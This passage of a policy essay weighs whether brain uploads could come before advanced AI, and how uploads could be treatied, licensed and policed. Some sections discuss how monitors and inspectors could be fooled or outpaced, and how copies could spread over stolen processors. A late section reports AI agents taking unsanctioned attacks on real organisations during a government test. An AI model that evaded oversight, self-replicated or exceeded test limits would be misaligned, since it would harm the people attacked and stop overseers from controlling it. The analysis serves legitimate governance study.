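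To get uploads first, the office would need a different rule, such as letting supervised, licensed teams study how the brain learns while banning everyone from using the results in AI. It would then have to keep valuable secrets for decades. The last section gave reasons to doubt that even one sealed project could do that.

The draft's definitions would also be a problem for uploads. The draft defines AI as any computational system that does tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, and training as any process that adjusts such a system's parameters by a learning method. Under these definitions, an upload is an AI, and the changes in its synapses as it learns could count as training. An upload that takes between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 operations a second would pass the limit of 10^24 operations in 12 to 39 days. The international office can grant exceptions, so the definitions needn't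 prevent uploads, but the governments would have to agree on an exception in advance.

The hold might also delay uploads. The draft allows narrow tools, such as programs that trace neurons, but it freezes general AI at about the present level and bans research on more efficient AI chips. Without better chips, running an upload might still cost nearly $40,000 an hour forty years later. That price would limit the number of early uploads, which has advantages, but few companies would pay for the research if they could never sell the result cheaply.

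### What existed at the end of 2026

None of the measures that governments and companies had announced by the end of 2026 would be nearly enough for uploads to come first. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord under which the companies accept internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), and it has no legal force. Nothing in it would keep a company from training a larger model.

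Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models, fine their developers and order a dangerous model off the European market. Developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train normally have extra duties, such as assessing serious risks. But that threshold doesn't limit how large a model can be, and the Act doesn't let the Commission stop a company in California from training a model that it never offers in Europe.

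America and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This resembles an early step in MIRI's proposal, in which the two countries first track their own chips and research, then open secure lines between officials and warn each other about large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel is useful, but neither country learns from it what the other is training.

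Companies have also paused on their own. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 covered part of its training and lasted two weeks, and its wider pause in September was to end once the company trusted its new safeguards. Each company chooses when to stop and resume, and none has offered to wait for a different technology.

Amodei's September essay usefully goes beyond these measures with a promise that Anthropic will give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Any longer hold would need evaluators with that access. The rest of the plan requires coordination among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. As The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains, Amodei also insists that China must not overtake America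 during a slowdown and supports limits on China's access to advanced chips. Those limits might preserve America's lead, but they also give China a reason to distrust the plan.

The US and Chinese governments, whose agreement matters most, had not accepted the idea. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump answered Amodei's appeal by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei turned to domestic law in his second essay, and according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wants AI legislation to have at least five central elements. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a version of their treaty paper in conference proceedings in July, they still wrote that the political will for the treaty did not exist.

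That could change quickly after a disaster or a near miss, as MIRI hopes. But a frightened government might want to ban AI for only five years. Supporters of uploads would have to persuade it to keep the ban for forty years while paying for research that might produce another kind of dangerous mind.

### Whether such a world would still need uploads

A hold this long would mean rival powers inspecting each other's data centres and researchers giving up one of the most profitable fields in the world. If governments could enforce that, they might have little use for uploads. People could spend fifty or a hundred years working out friendly AI for themselves, without the dangers of uploads. After half a century of careful work on AI's goals, going straight to AI might well be safer than developing uploads first.

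Scher and colleagues suggest ending the halt when researchers have been solving alignment problems for years and agree on methods that would work for a superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single AI project that the whole world could monitor, but none of their conditions involves an upload.

A supporter of uploads can answer that biological people may never meet those conditions, or not before the hold collapses. A new government might withdraw from the treaty. Leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might decide to build superintelligence first. Suppose the hold has a 2% chance of failing each year, and biological researchers need 60 years to learn how to make AI friendly. The chance that the hold fails before they finish is 70%. Now suppose uploads who think a hundred times faster than humans arrive after 40 years and take over the remaining 20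 years of work. If 90% of that work is thinking and the rest goes at normal speed, they finish in just over two years, and the chance of failure falls to 57%.

Uploads help in this example because the problem takes so long to solve. If biological researchers could solve it in 30 years, they would finish a decade before the first upload. Uploads would also have to avoid weakening the hold, which is doubtful once some of the people governments are watching can think a hundred times faster than the inspectors.

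Preparing for uploads also makes a collapse of the treaty more dangerous. The draft lets countries keep their AI chips, so a government that abandoned the treaty could start training large models quite soon. If neuroscientists had spent the decades under the treaty learning how the brain works, that government would also have their results. A hold that failed in its thirty-fifth year could leave the world with no uploads and a much better idea of how to build neuromorphic AI than it has now.

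## How AI research would be policed once uploads exist

If the hold on AI lasts until uploads arrive, somebody will then have to stop the uploads, or the companies that own them, from building an unfriendly AI. Nesov warned that uploads reduce the risk only if people manage them closely, which may be impossible once the technology has spread.

Early uploads would be easy to find. As long as each one needed about 20,000 chips, only governments and very large companies could run them, and some years might pass before anyone sold copies. A government that understood the danger could use those years to write laws and train inspectors. But the inspectors might have to follow the work of researchers who think far faster than they do.

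### Inspecting fast researchers

At 1,000 times human speed, an upload does a year of research in under nine hours. If inspectors visit her laboratory once a month, she experiences 83 years between visits. An on-site inspector wouldn't help much, because a ten-minute call to headquarters takes a week of the upload's time. OpenAI's monitoring, which is meant to flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes, would still give her more than ten days of her own time before it flagged anything.

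Fast uploads weaken controls on research much more than controls on hardware. Human inspectors could still watch an upload's large training runs, much as they would under MIRI's draft treaty, but they couldn't follow the thinking that came before those runs. In 83 subjective years, an upload might find a way to train a dangerous AI on a few dozen chips, while the inspectors kept looking for runs that need thousands.

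Present computers can't run uploads anywhere near this fast. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates a limit of about five times human speed. The program has to update every neuron once for every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At ten times human speed, each step has to fit into 10 microseconds, and the neuron calculations alone take about 11. Running at 1,000 times human speed would require very different hardware, because each step would have to fit into a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels only 30 metres.

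| Speed-up | Calendar time for a year of research | Upload's time between monthly inspections | Upload's time in a four-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73 days | 5 months | 20 years |
| 100 | 3.7 days | 8 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 83 years | 4,000 years |

Human inspectors could probably cope with the first row, and they could cope with the others if the law made owners pause their uploads during inspections. Suppose inspectors need one hour to check 100 hours of an upload's research. At 1,000 times human speed, she does the research in six minutes and then waits an hour. She still averages about 91 times human speed, but a rival who skipped the inspections would work eleven times faster than her.

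A government that wanted to inspect uploads' research without slowing it down would need inspectors who were also uploads, or machines of similar speed. Djbinder sees little reason to add expensive uploads to oversight bodies when biological people could use AI tools instead. That seems right for routine work, such as searching an upload's notes for banned subjects and pausing her if any are found. But an AI that could judge whether a new idea about learning was dangerous would need to understand AI research very well, and people would need some reason to trust it.

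### Using a lead

Policing is simplest while only one project has uploads, because nobody has to inspect the rest of the world. Salamon compares this situation to the nuclear bomb, which the United States had four years before any other country. If a project had the same lead in uploads and ran them at 1,000 times human speed, it would have the equivalent of 4,000 years to design safety measures.

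The plan works only if a project has a long lead and very fast hardware, and the people running it choose to spend the time on safety. Scher and colleagues put China's best AI company only about six months behind America's. At five times human speed, uploads could do two and a half years of human research in six months. Time spent waiting for experiments would reduce the value of a lead. If such waiting makes up a tenth of safety research, Salamon's four years are worth at most forty years of human research, however fast the uploads think.

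A rival could also steal the lead. Spies helped Soviet physicists shorten America's lead on the atomic bomb to four years. A thief who copied an upload would get a trained researcher who remembered the whole project, which is much more useful than a set of drawings. The file would be hard to steal because djbinder estimates its size at 3 to 5 petabytes, which would take a month or more to send at ten gigabits a second. But a thief might not need the upload, since a description of its best idea for training AI could fit in an email.

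### Copies that watch one another

Shulman thinks superorganisms, his name for self-sacrificing groups of copies, could do police work that separate individuals couldn't. A government could staff a police force with copies of one trustworthy upload, resetting them regularly so their loyalties never had time to change. Shulman imagines enough of them to assign one to every other resident.

This requires an officer who doesn't mind her copies being deleted. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. More than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. An officer whose employer deletes her and restarts her from last week's copy is somewhat worse off than the traveller, because nobody keeps her memories of that week. But some people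 might accept this for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death, and the government needs to find only one of them because it can copy her.

As long as uploads are expensive to run, using them to police research will be expensive too. If each researcher had her own officer, the chips that could run 2,000 uploads at the end of 2026 would support 1,000 researchers and 1,000 officers. Sharing officers would be cheaper, but each officer would have less time to understand what she was reading.

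Shulman's most useful idea is a way for two hostile countries to inspect each other. Each supplies a joint team with copies of an upload it trusts. The team runs inside an open-source program that both countries have examined and that protects the team from tampering. All the members see the same sensor feeds, and each can raise the alarm without the others' agreement. Their messages are short and public, which makes it hard to hide a code in them. The program regularly restores the inspectors to their earlier saved states, so they can't bring what they have seen back to their own countries.

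A common objection to arms inspections is that an inspector looking for violations can also look for targets. Letting inspectors report only whether they had found a violation would address this. Under MIRI's draft treaty, America or China could veto a challenge inspection of its own territory, but each might have less reason to do so if inspectors' reports were limited in this way.

The host country controls the building and the computers, so it could show the inspectors a false picture of the laboratory, or run a program that only looked like the agreed one. Inspectors whose memories are erased every week also can't notice that a harmless-looking project has been moving towards AI for a year. They could keep notes, but useful notes would contain some of the secrets that the host wants them to forget.

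A large force of inspectors copied from one person adds much less security than the same number of unrelated people, because the copies may all make the same mistakes. Suppose a deception has a 10% chance of fooling any one inspector. The chance of it fooling five unrelated people is one in 100,000. For five copies of one person who see the same evidence, the chance could be close to 10%. Using one upload from each of two countries would reduce it to about 1%, provided that the two had different weaknesses.

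In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that shared values can hold very large groups together. Even people with exactly the same values can coordinate badly. He observes that both evolution and human organisations produce strong loyalty on small scales and much less on large ones. Copies assigned to different tasks would learn different things, and it might be impossible to merge them back into one mind. An owner who kept restarting all the copies from one version would lose much of what they had learned.

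Hanson would rely more on property rights, contracts and trade. An upload could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy is made, including what resources it starts with and that its life ends when it can no longer pay. The system would already have to protect uploads from theft and enslavement by strangers, so extending that protection to copies of the same person would take little extra effort.

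Hanson is probably right that trade needs no superorganism. A superorganism is better suited to police work, because an inspector's job is narrow and she can lose a week's memories without much harm. Contracts also work less well against someone about to build a superintelligence, because she may expect to be beyond any court's reach by the time her case is heard. But Hanson's doubts about large scales still apply to a global police force, which would have to work in many countries and understand many kinds of research.

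### One authority for the whole world

If enough countries joined Shulman's inspection system, it could grow into the sort of upload singleton described earlier, which could control the pace of AI research everywhere. Shulman thinks uploads would probably want a singleton because it could also end the ruinous competition among them.

Shulman also describes how one country could stop a race to build AI without its rivals' agreement. With uploads doing the work, an economy might double in size every few weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would grow more than 8,000-fold in a year, and a country that started a few months before its rivals might become strong enough to disarm them. But the winner would be the country that had moved fastest, possibly by ignoring precautions.

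A singleton needn't be a dictatorship. In *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, a LessWrong discussion of Hanson's reply, a commenter points out that a commission able to overcome any local challenge to its authority would count as a singleton. A world federation with elections could also qualify if no member was strong enough to defy it. But Shulman warns that competition may change the uploads' values before they form a singleton, so he recommends choosing, testing and educating the earliest uploads with great care.

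In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin proposes that the first upload police AI research. The term "AI Nanny" comes from Ben Goertzel, who suggested building a mildly superintelligent AI to prevent anything more dangerous. Turchin objects that such a nanny would be as hard to control as any other superintelligence. He argues that an upload would be no smarter than a person, and her brain would be too complicated for her to redesign. She could train for years beforehand in programming, moral philosophy and AI safety. Her software would then act as an operating system for most of the world's computers and watch for anyone building dangerous AI.

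An upload guardian running at 1,000 times human speed could read about as much as 1,000 people who never sleep, but the world has billions of computers. Ordinary programs would therefore have to do nearly all the monitoring and send her the few cases that need judgement. A large office of biological people could also judge those cases, though more slowly. Turchin partly concedes this. He thinks uploading technology is too far behind, and expects the most likely guardian to be either a rougher working model of a human mind or a group of people with specialised AI tools, probably inside an agency such as America's NSA.

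Turchin also lists many ways the upload could fail. She might become corrupt, fall ill, feel like a slave, or revolt, and small changes to the model might unbalance her as a drug would. He replies that most people don't behave badly by default, that testers would find many of the faults, and that specialised AI could correct some of them. He also claims that she couldn't hide her thoughts, because they would take the form of an inner conversation that others could read. That seems much too confident, because people do a lot of thinking without words, and others could have a complete record of her brain's activity without understanding it.

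The greater difficulty is getting the guardian's software onto the world's computers. Turchin admits that nobody knows how to get the world to accept her without a war. He hopes people would buy her as a useful product, but those with something to hide would be the least likely to install her.

### Licences for chips, copies and speed

A government could start by requiring a licence to run an upload. The licence could limit the owner's chips, the number of copies, their speed and any changes to their minds. Limiting uploads to human speed would let human inspectors keep up with them. But an owner could then run 1,000 copies at human speed instead of one upload at 1,000 times that speed. Those copies would still amount to a large research institute, and the limit would also slow any uploads working on safety.

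*3. Uploading* suggests forbidding most of an upload's special abilities or attaching conditions to them. Someone who wanted to copy or upgrade herself might have to give up mental privacy, accept changes that made her care more about other people, or work under close supervision. All her copies would share a single vote, so nobody could win an election by duplicating themselves. These rules are sensible, but in the essay they would be enforced by a friendly superintelligent AI at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload. If people turned to uploads because they couldn't build friendly AI, they would have no such enforcer. They would have to keep uploads close to ordinary human ability so that less capable officers could still restrain them.

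Licensing is easiest while uploads need too much hardware to hide. If the number of chips needed to run an upload halved every two years, it would fall from 20,000 to 100 in about fifteen years, and 100 chips would be few enough to escape most inspectors.

The fall could also be sudden. Engineers can sometimes train a small neural network to imitate a much larger system, a process called distillation. Djbinder cites an estimate that 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of one H100 chip, may be enough for the brain's cognitive work. If distillation could reduce an upload to that size, the chips that could run 2,000 uploads before could run 40 million. Djbinder doubts that anyone could preserve a person's long-term development this way in a reasonable time. But a secret AI project needs only a capable researcher, and its owner may not care whether the upload still has the original person's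 character.

### Who controls the processors

All these arrangements fail if people can steal computing power. A licence for 100 copies doesn't limit their number if the copies can break into other people's machines and run there. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can essentially enforce their rights to processor time. If processor time is ultimately easy to steal, they think the arrival of uploads is more likely to destabilise relations between countries.

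If processor time is secure against theft, an owner can run only as many uploads as she can pay for, and a government can see who is buying chips. Without that security, a skilled upload can copy herself onto machines she has taken over and use each copy to take over more. If the number of copies doubled every week, one upload would become over 1,000 in ten weeks. As long as a copy needs 20,000 chips, a thief must take over a whole data centre to run one, and somebody will soon notice. If distillation cuts that to one chip, thieves could hide copies among millions of ordinary programs.

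There is now some evidence on how AI affects computer security. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of security tasks, in human working time, that AI models can complete with 80% reliability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models did better than either trend predicted. One of them, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, also completed simulated attacks on two small company networks, in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other.

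The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the attack began with the intruder already inside. AISI therefore doesn't claim to know how well the models would do against well-defended systems. A data centre that housed uploads would presumably have strong defences. The main test also has few very long tasks, and some of the times given for humans are expert guesses.

Defenders can use the same models. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on using AI to harden systems and detect threats. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes an effort to apply advanced models to defence across the public sector. Futurescot reports that the National Cyber Security Centre is also launching a "Cyber Shield" of AI defences able to work at "speed and scale". This resembles the demand for inspectors as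 fast as the minds they inspect, and shows that governments already expect people to be too slow for some of this work.

AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine security test. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an attack through the software supply chain. Although AISI specialises in testing dangerous models, it failed to keep one within the limits of a test. This suggests that a government shouldn't assume it can keep a skilled mind inside a computer just because it owns the computer, though the incident doesn't show that agents can steal large amounts of processor time.

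Eckersley and Sandberg's condition was therefore in doubt at the end of 2026. AI had clearly become better at attacking computers, but tests on undefended networks can't show whether attackers were gaining more than defenders. This evidence would still matter in a world where uploads came first, because a hold on AI at its 2026 level would leave these models in use, and any upload or spy could use them.

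### Should the technology be open?

Eckersley and Sandberg think open technology would be safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They cite some arguments that computers can be secure, and so tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

Open development keeps any single group from getting uploads long before everyone else, and it lets outsiders look for faults in the software that runs people's minds. Shulman's joint inspection teams need this kind of openness, since neither country would trust its inspectors to a program it couldn't read.

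AI developers have already tried a form of openness by releasing models that anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists benefits including privacy, lower cost and some kinds of safety research. But users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. In 2026 the best open models matched the security skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

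A government might treat emulation software and uploads differently, because publishing the software lets experts check it, while publishing an upload permanently lets anyone run that person for any purpose. Eckersley and Sandberg's recommendation covers methods and code, so it doesn't require anyone to publish an upload. A hostile government could still use open software if it could scan its own volunteers, though at first only rich governments could afford the scanning.

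Openness also conflicts with Salamon's plan, because a project that publishes its methods gives away most of its lead. The choice between secrecy and openness therefore depends partly on whether the leading project can be trusted to use thousands of years of thinking time well on its own. People who distrust it have a reason to prefer openness, even if that weakens security.

### Rivals that stop being human

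Even if the computers were secure and every licensed company used only faithful uploads, one company could still gain an advantage by breaking the rules. It might give its uploads a working memory that held thousands of items at once, or let one copy pass a skill directly to another. After enough changes, its workers would have little in common with the people they came from. The company might also replace its uploads with AI designed for a purpose. Djbinder expects such AI to beat uploads at almost any intellectual task, even if engineers have used distillation to make the uploads cheaper to run.

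The police therefore have to control nearly all the world's computing power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that non-human minds get 100 times as much research out of each chip as uploads do. A secret project with 1% of the chips could then do slightly more research than uploads using all the rest. With a 1,000-to-one advantage, it would need only 0.1%. This exaggerates the danger in one respect, because a small project couldn't test its ideas at scale without more chips. But law-abiding companies might fall behind such a project even if they owned 95% of the chips.

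Supporters of uploads can answer that most companies would obey a reasonable law and that the police would start with far more resources than any criminal. Uploads might also find safe ways to improve themselves, so they would give up less by obeying. These replies are stronger within one country than between countries. Shulman notes that national rules could impose large economic costs, and that other countries might drop theirs to avoid falling behind a less regulated rival. If economies could double every few weeks, a government might have only months to decide whether to copy its rival or try to stop it.

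Salamon expects a world of uploads to end either with AGI or with a lasting halt to research. She lists human extinction, totalitarianism, and a controlled or uncontrolled jump to superintelligence as stable outcomes. On this view, policing can give researchers time to achieve a controlled jump, but it can't make a world of ordinary uploads last indefinitely.

### A police force that nobody can dismiss

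An authority that could stop every secret AI project would be able to inspect almost every computer, including those running people's minds. Shulman observes that the same force of copies could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He counts such totalitarianism as a threat to humanity's whole future, even if humans don't go extinct.

If the officers enforcing a ban on dangerous AI were fresh copies of one loyal uploaded person, they would never become disillusioned. This would make them good at enforcing the ban, but also at keeping a bad ruler in power. Past tyrannies have depended on large numbers of people who could change their minds, and soldiers have refused to fire on crowds and officials have leaked secrets. Past dictators have also grown old and died, but an uploaded dictator wouldn't age.

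They could make him more dangerous abroad too. Shulman gives the example of a country that can destroy its enemy by striking first, but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would consider that a disaster, but a superorganism could regard it as little worse than routinely deleting copies, since it could rebuild its population with what it captured. A country of ordinary people would be at a disadvantage in any confrontation with such an enemy, because its own threats to strike would be less believable.

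Some precautions would make tyranny harder. Several countries could each supply their own officers, so that copies of a single saved state would not control the whole force. Biological people could keep the power to switch off the computers, and the authority's messages could be public, as in Shulman's inspection teams. But each precaution could also be used to obstruct the police. For example, a country that can switch off the inspectors on its territory could do so just before starting a secret AI project.

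The danger also depends on how long the authority has to last. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance each year of turning into a permanent tyranny. The risk is then about 4% over forty years and 63% over 1,000 years. Someone who expects a very high risk from AI might reasonably accept 4% if forty years were long enough to make AI safe. The authority's powers could expire after a fixed term unless most countries voted to renew them, but by then its officers might control the computers that counted the votes.
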